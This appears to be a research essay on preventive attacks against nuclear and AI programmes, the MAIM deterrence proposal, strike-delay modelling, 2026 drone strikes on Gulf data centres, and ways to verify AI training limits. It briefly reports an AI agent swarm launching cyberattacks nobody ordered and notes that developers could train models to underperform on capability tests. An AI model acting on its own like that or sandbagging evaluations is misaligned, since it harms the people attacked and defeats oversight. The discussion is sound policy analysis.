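Indian officials feared that the rest of the world would condemn them for striking Pakistan's nuclear programme. Fuhrmann thinks a strike might well have started a war with Pakistan, so the small number of attacks understates how dangerous these programmes were. The North Korean case suggests that a deal can replace an attack even at a late stage, though that deal did not last.

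### Israel's attacks on Iraq and Syria

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that if Israel had not acted, Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and caused "another Holocaust". Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, but it was poorly placed to retaliate in 1981 because it was at war with Iran and had no border with Israel.

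Begin's fear may have been premature. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, reports evidence that Iraq wanted the reactor to gain expertise, not to make plutonium for bombs. Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed. Iraq had to take a slower technical route and wasted much effort, but a decade later it was close to being able to build a bomb. The 1991 Gulf War interrupted the work, although American bombers missed some sites because Washington did not know about them.

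A defender of the raid could answer that Iraq might eventually have sought a bomb anyway, with a working reactor to help it. The raid also persuaded France to stop assisting Iraq's nuclear programme. The raid's overall effect on when Iraq could have had a bomb is therefore uncertain, but there is stronger evidence that it made Iraq more determined to build one.

In January 1993 the United States fired cruise missiles at an Iraqi enrichment plant that had largely survived the Gulf War, to punish Iraq for obstructing UN inspectors. Fuhrmann judges that the strike significantly reduced Iraq's ability to enrich uranium by one of its methods. The strike is a close precedent for the enforcement that MIRI's draft agreement proposes, because it followed a breach of inspection rules. But Iraq had just lost a war and could do little in response, so the case is a poor guide to enforcement against a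 strong country.

In 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Bush thought the air force could destroy it with "no sweat", but he refused because he expected "severe blowback" if the United States bombed a country without warning or a public justification. This is better evidence than the Soviet case that political consequences can deter a state from attacking, because the military task looked easy.

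Israel, which feared a Syrian bomb much more, destroyed the reactor that September. It did not publicly admit the raid until 2018, and its silence made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. Syria bulldozed the remains. Few foreign leaders condemned the attack, and no replacement reactor is known.

Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the results differed because the programmes were at different stages. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive. A state that is further along may become more determined to get a bomb, though it also faces higher costs. A state that can already produce bomb material may speed up, because it has the knowledge to rebuild and a new reason to want a deterrent. She offers this as a hypothesis, and there are too few cases to test it properly.

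### The strikes on Iran

Iran belonged to the most advanced of these groups when Israel attacked it on 13 June 2025. Israel said it was acting to stop an Iranian bomb. In 2024 it had weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and damaged Iran's air defences, so it could expect a weaker response than in earlier years. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and killed about thirty people. On 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites, including the buried enrichment plant at Fordow. Iran then fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, but gave advance warning, and a ceasefire began two days after the American strikes.

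Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear programme differed widely. A leaked early American intelligence assessment put it at a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. International inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which made any estimate uncertain. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again in 2026, which suggests they did not think the first campaign had removed the danger.

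Messmer (2024), in *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme*, cited Osirak as a warning against miscalculation. A few days into the 2025 campaign, Chellaney (2025), in *Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear*, warned that the attacks might make an Iranian bomb inevitable. It took years to learn whether the Osirak attack had made Iraq more determined to build a bomb, and it may take years to learn the same about Iran.

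### Fuhrmann and Kreps's study

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) looks for a pattern in these decisions. It covers the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Most of the attacks happened during wars. Allied forces repeatedly attacked a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi sites in 1991. The paper counts only one peacetime strike in the period, the raid on Osirak.

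In a regression analysis, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with an outcome when other factors are held constant, the two main predictors of whether a state targeted a rival's nuclear programme were a history of violent conflict between them and an authoritarian government in the rival state. Past fighting makes a future nuclear attack easier to imagine, and leaders tend to see dictators as less restrained. Every state without nuclear weapons whose nuclear facilities were attacked was undemocratic, although several democracies had also pursued or considered nuclear weapons.

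For violent conflict, the study gives a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. A coefficient is not a probability. In a logistic model, the usual kind for yes-or-no outcomes, this one would multiply the odds by

e^2.845 ≈ 17,

with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2 to more than 120. The direction of the effect is therefore much clearer than its size. The absolute risk could also remain small. If the chance for two states without such a history were 1 in 10,000 a year, multiplying it by seventeen would still leave it below 1 in 500.

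Another team reran the study's data and code in 2020 and got the same coefficient, which rules out a simple calculation error. The list of cases may still have gaps, because governments hide plans they never carry out. Iraq also appears in it so often that the cases are not independent.

In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) doubted that a strike would work against Iran's scattered and possibly secret sites. They also judged an attack less likely than media coverage implied, partly because neither Israel nor the United States had fought a direct war with Iran. By October 2024 Israel and Iran were attacking each other directly, so that reason no longer held when Israel struck in 2025.

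The same predictors are mixed for the United States and China. The two countries fought each other in Korea, and China is authoritarian, so an American government might consider attacking a Chinese project. But they have avoided direct war for more than seventy years, and both have nuclear weapons, unlike the targets of nearly all these attacks.

Sobek, Foster and Robison studied armed disputes of all kinds, not only attacks on nuclear sites. Their evidence supports the idea that a nuclear weapons programme gives rivals a reason to settle existing disputes by force before the programme is complete. A rival might therefore start a war elsewhere without attacking the programme itself. In an AI race, for example, China might blockade Taiwan because it was losing.

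### Whether anyone attacked a nuclear-armed rival

Iraq is the clearest example of a state that attacked the nuclear facilities of a nuclear power. During the 1991 Gulf War it fired Scud missiles at Israel's nuclear site at Dimona, though none came close. Israel almost certainly had nuclear weapons by then, so the attack shows that such weapons do not deter every strike by a desperate government. But Iraq was already under heavy bombardment by an American-led coalition, and it was far too late to prevent an Israeli bomb. The case is therefore not evidence that a state at peace would risk attacking a nuclear power to stop it from gaining a new technology.

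The Soviet Union considered a preventive attack on China in 1969, five years after the first Chinese nuclear test. Some Americans called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, but neither government went ahead.

When Israel attacked Iraq and Syria, and when Israel and the United States attacked Iran, the attackers had nuclear weapons and the targets had none. Israel was protecting its position as the only nuclear power in the region. These attacks fit Burdette and Demelash's judgement that a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly than to prevent one. In 1967 Egypt, which trailed Israel in nuclear development, considered attacking Israel's programme but did not.

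The nuclear record is weaker evidence of how states would respond to a technology that seemed likely to make nuclear weapons useless. Robert Johnson advised restraint partly because he thought a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia. An adviser who expected superintelligence to give a rival a decisive strategic advantage could not argue for restraint on those grounds.

### How AI differs

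Civilian uses might not protect AI projects from attack. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which France had supplied for peaceful research, and Iraq repeatedly bombed an unfinished Iranian power station at Bushehr. But an AI data centre may serve customers in many countries, including the attacker's own, so destroying it could hurt neutral states and the attacker's economy. Ordinary commercial work could also make a military project harder to recognise.

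Governments ran the main nuclear weapons programmes, whereas private companies own the leading American AI projects. A rival state might feel less threatened by a company looking for customers than by a weapons laboratory. But it might also doubt a government's promise of restraint if that government did not fully control the companies or know what their newest systems could do.

A nuclear test is a clear threshold, and visible preparations usually come before it. American analysts saw a test tower in western China in satellite photographs, but most still misjudged when the test would happen. Stokes warned that AGI might arrive without any such signal.

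Iraq's and Syria's nuclear programmes each depended on one main site when Israel attacked them. A large AI industry has many data centres and spare copies of trained models, so it resembles Iran's scattered programme more than Iraq's Osirak reactor. The industry's engineers would also know how to rebuild.

Speed may be the most important difference between the nuclear cases and AI. Mao Zedong ordered a full-scale nuclear programme in January 1955, and China tested its first bomb almost ten years later. American officials had more than three years between Kennedy's first approach to Khrushchev and the test, long enough to study an attack, find its weaknesses and get used to the idea of a nuclear-armed China. If a decisive advance in AI took only a few months, leaders might have to decide whether to attack before anyone had done that work. A short delay would also be worth more to an attacker.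 Robert Johnson did not think that a delay of four or five years justified the risks of attacking China, but a one-year delay could decide an AI race in which the leader was six months ahead.

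## Whether an attack could stop a rival, and whether the threat deters

A one-year delay might decide an AI race, but it is unclear whether an attack could cause one. This matters a great deal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the form of deterrence that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence rather than wait to be dominated, and they think the fear of sabotage could deter anyone from making such a bid.

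### What MAIM proposes

MAIM is partly a forecast and partly a recommendation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the forecast already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because each can disrupt the others' projects. A government could attack because it fears that a rival would use superintelligence for conquest, or because it fears that the rival would lose control of it.

They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs carry out AI research without human help and a small lead could quickly grow. Rivals would respond in stages, starting with espionage and secret interference with training. They could then move on to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, and finally to hostilities unrelated to AI.

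Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja defended the recommendation in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They expect states to threaten sabotage whether or not anyone approves of MAIM, so they want governments to make the threats more orderly. Governments would tell each other which kinds of research they would attack and how their responses would escalate. They would avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that rivals took it as preparation for a bid for dominance. They would also gradually open their projects to inspection. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* suggests that an AI could inspect a rival's code and report only whether it complied. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to prevent a disaster for some years while states build something more reliable.

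### A comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name is a play on mutual assured destruction, the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective and find that AI sabotage lacks or may lack most of them.

| Feature | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
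|---|---|---|
| Clear trigger | A nuclear launch | Gradual progress with no obvious threshold |
| Visibility | Radar and satellites can detect missiles in flight | Rivals may hide a project or misjudge its abilities |
| Attribution | The victim usually knows who attacked | AI could help an attacker imitate another country |
| Surviving a first strike | Enough weapons survive to retaliate | Nobody knows what an advanced AI attack could disable |
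| Effect of the response | Almost certain devastation | Perhaps only a delay |
| Control | Weapons do nothing until people launch them | An AI may escape human control |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know what would happen | Few governments think in these terms |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test, because nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts before its rival's project succeeds, as the United States has done against Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that the state therefore does not need forces that can survive a first strike. The builder also does not need to know who would sabotage its project, since the prospect of losing it is discouraging no matter who the saboteur is.

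This is a good answer about attribution, but MAIM lacks what made nuclear deterrence stable because it depends on a first strike that works. The RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the Cold War did not become a direct war because neither side could gain from striking first.

Nuclear deterrence would also interfere with MAIM, because a country whose data centres were attacked would still have its missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja cite American generals' threat of a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack as an example of a vague threat that works. But the same threat would discourage China from crippling an American AI project with a cyberattack, which is one of the main responses MAIM relies on.

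### A red line that rivals can see

To deter anyone, a state has to declare a red line and notice when someone crosses it. David Abecassis, who also worked on MIRI's draft agreement, lists the conditions for successful deterrence in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). The first three are that a builder cannot reach the dangerous result without crossing the red line, that rivals can monitor the line, and that they can explain clearly where it is.

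An intelligence recursion does badly on all three. Developers already use AI to help with AI research, and the human share of the work could shrink gradually, with no particular day on which it became fully automated. Wildeford and Delaney compare this to slicing a salami, since no single step seems worth a war. Abecassis adds that the line comes very late, because once AIs are doing all the research, their owner may be close to having a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal. People also keep finding ways to get more out of a model after training, so even its developers may misjudge what it can do, and foreign spies would know less than the developers.

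According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also argue that a red line need not be precise, and an example from Delaney supports them. Nobody has defined exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO countries would not respond.

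The example is less helpful than it looks, because a pilot knows when he has crossed a border. A company may not know when its research has become a recursion, and its government may find out later still. Rivals would have to rely on indirect signs, and false alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose that in any year there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival has begun a recursion. Intelligence agencies would detect it 90 per cent of the time, and would raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years in which it had not happened. The chance that a given alarm was real would be

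(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32.

A government that attacked at every alarm would be wrong about two times out of three. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr warned of this sort of danger, a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. An escalation ladder makes mistakes less damaging, because a government could respond to a doubtful alarm by demanding an explanation or carrying out minor sabotage. But the government would need time to escalate, and it might have none if the alarm was real.

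Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which would reduce false alarms. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot make a believable threat unless it can tell when a rival crosses the red line, and it is supposed to gain that ability from the inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with ordinary spying and add inspections later, which avoids the problem if spying reveals enough to make the threat believable.

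Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could see these far more easily than they could see what researchers were doing. But the world would have to wait for some of the benefits of AI. An early line also makes the threat harder to believe, as with MIRI's training limits, because few leaders would risk a war over computers that could not yet endanger anyone.

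### The ability to stop a project

Hendrycks and Khoja, writing in 2025, think that states clearly can stop a rival by attacking it. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that their owners cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies was lax at the time, and the supply chain for the best chips has a few fragile links. Protecting all this would take years and slow the builder down.

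But damaging a project is easier than stopping it. Developers watch their training runs closely and can restore an earlier saved version if someone tampers with one. The Stuxnet computer worm, probably the most famous act of cyber sabotage, damaged only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached, by the estimate Abecassis uses. He has taken part in tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams routinely sabotaged each other's AI. The attacks slowed both sides, but he had not seen them halt development in any game, even when the players used missiles. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

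In 2026 a researcher whom Delaney had mentored published a quantitative model of how much time such strikes would gain. It measures AI progress in "effective compute", which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. An algorithm that gets the same result with half as many operations doubles effective compute without any new chips. The model assumes that a superintelligence requires a certain amount of effective compute and forecasts when the United States and China would each reach that amount. It then removes some of a country's computing power on a chosen date and calculates how long this would delay the country.

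The mildest attacks in the model hit either existing data centres or the production of new chips. Destroying data centres alone had little effect on the timetable, even when it removed up to 90 per cent of a country's computing power. Attacks on chip production caused much longer delays if they came early, but achieved little once the victim had installed most of the chips it needed. Combining the two made the effect last longer. Destroying new data centres each month as they opened caused the longest delays. However, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed the victim by more than three years. The researcher suggests thinking of an extensive attack as causing a delay of roughly one to five years.

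The delays are short because most of the chips that a growing industry will use do not exist yet. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and doubles its total every year, so that it would have 200 units after one year and 400 after two. If an attack destroys 90 units but the country still buys the 100 new units it had planned for the first year and the 200 for the second, it will have 110 after one year and 310 after two. Without the attack, it would have reached 110 in less than two months, so after one year it is about ten months behind. After two years it is about four months behind.

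Software progress shrinks the delay further. If software efficiency kept tripling each year, as Scher and colleagues estimated, the country in the example would be four months behind after the first year instead of ten. But researchers need chips to test their ideas. If losing 90 units slowed them so much that software efficiency rose by only 50% that year, the country would be almost nine months behind.

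The strike model's results therefore depend heavily on a forecast of software progress that nobody can check yet. In that forecast, AIs take over more of the research as superintelligence approaches, so software improves very quickly near the end. Strikes would gain more time than the model suggests if progress depends more on large experiments, and less time if a few clever algorithms matter most.

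The victim could also pool its remaining chips. In the model, a government responds to an attack by giving nine-tenths of the country's surviving computing power to the leading developer, which uses all of it for research. This almost cancelled the effect of a combined strike on data centres and chip production. If the leading developer had 20 per cent of the country's chips and an attack destroyed 70 per cent of all of them, the developer would receive nine-tenths of the remaining 30 per cent, or 27 per cent of the original total, which is more than it had before the attack. The researcher warns that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could backfire by frightening the US government into pooling the country's chips.

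Real delays could be longer than those in the model, because some of its assumptions favour the victim. In the model, the victim keeps buying chips on schedule however much damage it suffers, but private investors and insurers might refuse to pay for buildings that were likely to be bombed, leaving the government to pay. The model also covers only the loss of computing power, not the loss of skilled people or of trust in AI that a rival might have tampered with. But an attacker would also have to succeed against dozens of defended sites on the territory of a nuclear power. The researcher thinks this would be enormously difficult for the United States and almost infeasible for China, which would have more targets and a military less able to reach them. This is a problem for MAIM, because China is the country usually expected to need the threat.

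### Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Iran attacked large commercial data centres in 2026. The United States and Israel killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February, and Iran retaliated by firing drones and missiles at Gulf states, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026). On 1 March drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates that belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage and loss of power in a statement quoted in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported that banking and payment services failed.

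AWS divides each region into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. Two of the three zones in the Emirates went down together, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The article cites the Uptime Institute, which called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of AWS's size. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that the usual backup arrangements failed because several sites were damaged at the same time.

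Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said the data centres supported American military and intelligence networks, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran hits Amazon Web Services building in Bahrain*, published after a further strike later in March. The American military did use AWS, including to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but it did not disclose whether the attacks had affected its operations. *Data Center Warfare* (Vogt and Kollars, 2026) adds that another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai about a month after the first strikes, and that Iran then declared eighteen large technology companies legitimate military targets.

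The damage lasted much longer than AWS first expected. In the spring, the company predicted that repairs would take several months. On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, it announced that it could not restore data stored only in one of the three Emirati zones. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that the company's Bahrain region was effectively offline. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that the Emirates were considering putting data centres underground.

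These attacks support Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that drones can put a very expensive data centre out of use for a long time. They are weaker evidence that an attack could stop an AI project. Iran was punishing the United States and its partners, not trying to prevent anybody from training a model. AWS could send customers to other regions and had little reason to rush repairs that more fighting might undo. A government racing to build superintelligence would have far stronger reasons to rebuild, and it could do so elsewhere. The Emirates' interest in putting data centres underground also suggests that the first successful attack makes later ones harder.

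The war is even weaker evidence of how a nuclear power would respond. The United States was already bombing Iran when the drones struck, so nobody can tell how much force it would have used over the data centres alone. The two countries were observing an uneasy truce by the time Tom's Hardware published *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. Iran was already under attack and had less to lose from provoking its enemy, as was Iraq when it fired missiles at Israel's nuclear site in 1991. The sites Iran hit were also in two small countries without nuclear weapons, and a Chinese strike on data centres in Virginia would be a far greater provocation.

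### The will to carry out the threat

Most governments regard training an AI as a normal commercial activity and firing missiles at a data centre as an act of war. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM would work only if those attitudes changed a lot. A leader would have to be confident that a rival was about to gain complete dominance, and prefer risking nuclear war to accepting that dominance. They suspect that China's leaders might choose to risk American domination instead.

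Hendrycks and Khoja answer that attitudes follow strategic facts, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also reject the complaint by Rehman and his co-authors that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive", because they see the state that seeks total dominance as the aggressor and a state that sabotages it as defending itself. That position would be reasonable if everyone agreed on what the project was for. But an American company that said it was developing medicines would hardly accept a Chinese description of its work as a bid for world domination, and neither would most US allies.

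They are more persuasive about the lower steps of the escalation ladder, spying and cyberattacks. Intelligence agencies routinely spy on foreign technology and military hackers prepare attacks on it, so neither needs a new theory of superintelligence to start. Governments are clearly willing to do these things, but that doesn't show that anyone would order a missile strike if spying and hacking failed.

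Delaney put numbers on the argument in December 2025, with China as the attacker:

- a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone had superintelligence
- a 60 per cent chance that China would then take action that delayed American AI by at least six months
- a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war.

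Multiplying the three estimates gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM accurately describes events. If all three were ten percentage points lower, the result would be 15 per cent, and if they were ten points higher, it would be 39 per cent. Delaney recognises that the three steps also affect each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. The strike model makes the second step look harder than it did in 2025. A small attack might not cause a six-month delay, and an attack large enough to be sure of one would be much more likely to start a war.

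Timing makes the decision even harder. In the strike model, early attacks gain the most time, but a leader would have little proof until later that the rival's project was dangerous. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could probably block the attack. A leader who waited to be sure might therefore lose the ability to carry out the threat.

### A reward for holding back

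For deterrence to work, a builder must also be better off stopping than carrying on. Rehman and his co-authors see a basic flaw in MAIM, because a builder that gives up its project loses about as much as one that carries on until its rivals wreck it. The builder may as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let sole possession of superintelligence be worth 100 to a builder, let the attempt cost 10, and let q be the chance that sabotage stops it. The attempt is then worth

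100 × (1 − q) − 10.

If the builder gets nothing for holding back, it will go ahead unless sabotage has more than a 90 per cent chance of succeeding, and none of the evidence suggests that sabotage is so reliable. If it expects to get 40 for holding back, perhaps because its rivals also stop or because everyone shares the technology later, it will go ahead only if that chance is below 50 per cent. Even fairly unreliable sabotage can therefore deter a builder that has a good alternative, but the builder must believe it will get that alternative. If it thinks it has only a one-in-four chance of receiving the 40, sabotage must succeed at least 80 per cent of the time to deter it.

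Without such a reward, the threat would have to be more severe. Abecassis distinguishes denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from punishment, which harms the state that acts even if it succeeds. Wrecking an AI project is denial, and a mere delay seems unlikely to deter a state that has a chance of world dominance. He therefore expects states to end up threatening punishment, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Such threats are more likely to lead to war.

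Hendrycks and Khoja think that sabotage would still be useful against a builder that refused to stop. The builder would have to spend money on protection that could have gone into research. If it knew that its rivals were most likely to attack a recursion, it might choose a safer way of making progress instead. And if it rejected inspections and talks while fortifying its data centres, its rivals would know that it was hostile. These effects all seem plausible, but they suggest that MAIM would only slow the race and make it somewhat safer, rather than deter everyone from starting it.

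MAIM also requires builders to stay vulnerable. To make it work, they might locate data centres far from cities, so that sabotage would kill fewer people, and forgo the very highest level of cybersecurity, as Delaney suggests. A government would accept this only if it trusted its rivals not to attack while it kept to the rules. Weaker security would help criminals and terrorists as well as foreign governments, and a thief who copied a powerful model would not be bound by any understanding between Washington and Beijing.

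Mazarr recommends nearly the opposite. Under his "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would watch foreign progress closely, keep investing so that it did not fall far behind, and protect and disperse its data centres so that no attack could cripple them. Mazarr admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so the plan would have to rely mostly on protecting and dispersing the data centres. Frelinger and Mueller also look to resilience to discourage attacks.

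Mazarr and the supporters of MAIM disagree mainly about speed. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no single moment would offer total control. Hendrycks and Khoja take seriously the possibility of a recursion that puts its builder far ahead of everyone else within months. If Mazarr is right, states following MAIM would be threatening war over a danger that never appears. But a promise not to attack would probably collapse at the first credible report of a recursion if Hendrycks and Khoja are right.

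Hiding and fortifying a project makes it harder to attack but also harder for rivals to understand, which is a drawback under either view. A rival that saw the fortifications going up might decide to strike before they were finished. Building them early, while nobody expects a breakthrough, would be safer than starting in the middle of a crisis.

### Whether weak attacks make war less likely

If bombing data centres delays a rival by only a year or two, a government has much less reason to risk a nuclear war by doing it. The strike model's results therefore make a planned war between the United States and China seem slightly less likely. They also make MAIM a weaker deterrent, because a builder that has seen them will not expect its rivals to attack and will have less reason to slow down.

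Sabotage could still continue, since a cyberattack that gains two months may be worthwhile if nobody can prove who did it. Abecassis's exercises settled into roughly that pattern. Governments have tolerated a lot of hacking without going to war, but each operation would carry some risk of hurting people or spreading to systems that control weapons.

Weak attacks are more dangerous when leaders overestimate their effect. A government that believed one small strike would cripple a rival for a decade might order it, discover within weeks that the rival was pooling its remaining chips, and then have to accept failure or attack again on a larger scale. Governments therefore have good reason to study the limits of sabotage, even if doing so makes their threats sound less impressive.

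Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if milder measures, such as disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models, no longer worked. It is hard to say how many leaders would choose war, since they would still face nuclear retaliation, but Russia has a large nuclear arsenal and little influence over the AI race.

In a close race, even a short delay could put the attacker ahead. The former leader would then have the same motive to attack, as well as a grievance and most of its armed forces intact. If it struck back, the two countries could end up at war, with the gap between them in the race to superintelligence about the same as before.

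On balance, if an attack would do little to stop a rival, a deliberate war over AI is probably less likely, mainly because the threat to attack is less believable. Making the threat publicly could undo part of that benefit. A government that had promised to strike if a rival crossed a certain line would find it harder to hold back, even if its own experts said the strike would achieve little, because backing down could make its promises about Taiwan or its allies look empty too.

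## Agreements that rival builders could make and keep

Public threats to attack make it harder for a government to hold back in a crisis, so rival builders have good reason to reach agreements before a crisis begins. Several arrangements would lower the risk of war without banning the technology.

| Arrangement | Cause of war it addresses | Easiest way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Hotlines and incident notices | Mistaking an accident for an attack | Stay silent or lie |
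| Shared information on compute and capabilities | Information problem | Hide the best system |
| Verified limits on the most dangerous training | Fear of a sudden shift in power | Train on undeclared chips |
| A joint international project | Commitment problem over who gets the technology first | Run a secret national project too |
| Binding promises to share the gains | Commitment problem over what the winner does next | Stop sharing after winning |

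### Hotlines and incident notices

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they promised to tell each other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. A hotline for AI would let officials explain an accident before the other side took it for an attack.

AI has already produced accidents that could look like attacks. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The swarm hurt no one and did little economic damage, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's network on their own, Beijing would see an attack from American computers and might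 not believe that no American had ordered it.

A denial alone would not help much, because a government that had ordered the attack would deny it too. A caller could be more convincing by handing over the technical details needed to block the agents, since a real attacker would rarely want to help the victim stop the attack.

A party to a hotline agreement could cheat by passing off a deliberate attack as an accident, or could leave a call unanswered. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. Some Chinese analysts also object that crisis channels encourage American forces to take more risks near China's coast. Supporters can reply that a hotline costs little and that both sides need it most when they trust each other least. But a hotline works by clearing up misunderstandings, so it would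 not stop a state that correctly sees its rival growing stronger and deliberately attacks to prevent it.

### Shared information on compute and capabilities

Governments could regularly tell each other how many advanced chips they have, where their largest training runs take place and how their newest systems perform on tests of dangerous abilities. This would reduce false alarms about a rival's breakthrough. In the earlier example, only about a third of alarms were real. If sharing information cut the chance of a false alarm in a year without a breakthrough from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, about 70 per cent of alarms would be real.

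In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why states seldom agree to this kind of openness. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. For example, an inspector who counts chips also learns where a missile would do the most damage. Katzke and Futerman think this problem is manageable for superintelligence, because rivals can already see the largest data centres from space. They suggest keeping the computers that train the most advanced AI separate from those that run military systems, so that inspecting the training computers would reveal little about the military ones.

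A developer can misrepresent its models' capabilities more easily than its chip count. It could submit an older model for testing, or train its best one to do badly on the tests. To address this within a single country, Amodei proposes "embedded evaluators", outsiders with the same sort of access as employees, who would examine both a company's finished models and how it trains them. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to Amodei (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026), Anthropic committed to this in September 2026 and had begun working with such evaluators by November.

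Evaluators like these would be less convincing abroad. The Chinese government has little reason to trust an American non-profit, and no American company would let Chinese evaluators test its best model. The two countries could still agree on common tests, exchange the results, and compare them with what their spies had found. But even an honest exchange could alarm a state that learned it was further behind than it had thought, just as Britain became more willing to fight once it understood Hitler's aims.

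### How verification of a training limit would work

Two rival governments could limit the most dangerous training by forbidding runs above a certain size unless both approved. MIRI's draft ban sets its limits below today's leading systems, but rival builders could set theirs above those systems and keep selling what they already have. The aim would be to prevent power from shifting faster than the governments could bargain.

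*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) groups ten ways of checking compliance by how much co-operation each requires. Some require none, since satellites can photograph large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and intelligence agencies can study electricity use, customs records and payments, and listen to whistleblowers.

These methods work well for finding very large projects. According to the draft agreement, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform about 10²² operations in a week. At that rate, a run of 10²⁷ operations lasting a hundred days would take about 112,000 chips. Servers holding that many chips draw about 140 megawatts, too much to hide easily. But a run of 10²⁴ operations would need only 1,600 chips for a week and about 2 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use.

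Other methods need the host country's permission. Inspectors could visit chip factories to record how many chips they make, then visit data centres to see where the chips went. To find out what the chips were doing, they could use a scheme from Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model it is training.
2. The developer keeps a full record of every large training run, including the data and intermediate versions of the model.
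3. Inspectors pick chips at random, and the developer has to match their fingerprints to a declared run.
4. Inspectors repeat short stretches of the run to confirm that the record is genuine.

They would not have to examine many chips. If 5 per cent of the chips at declared sites had worked on a secret run, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

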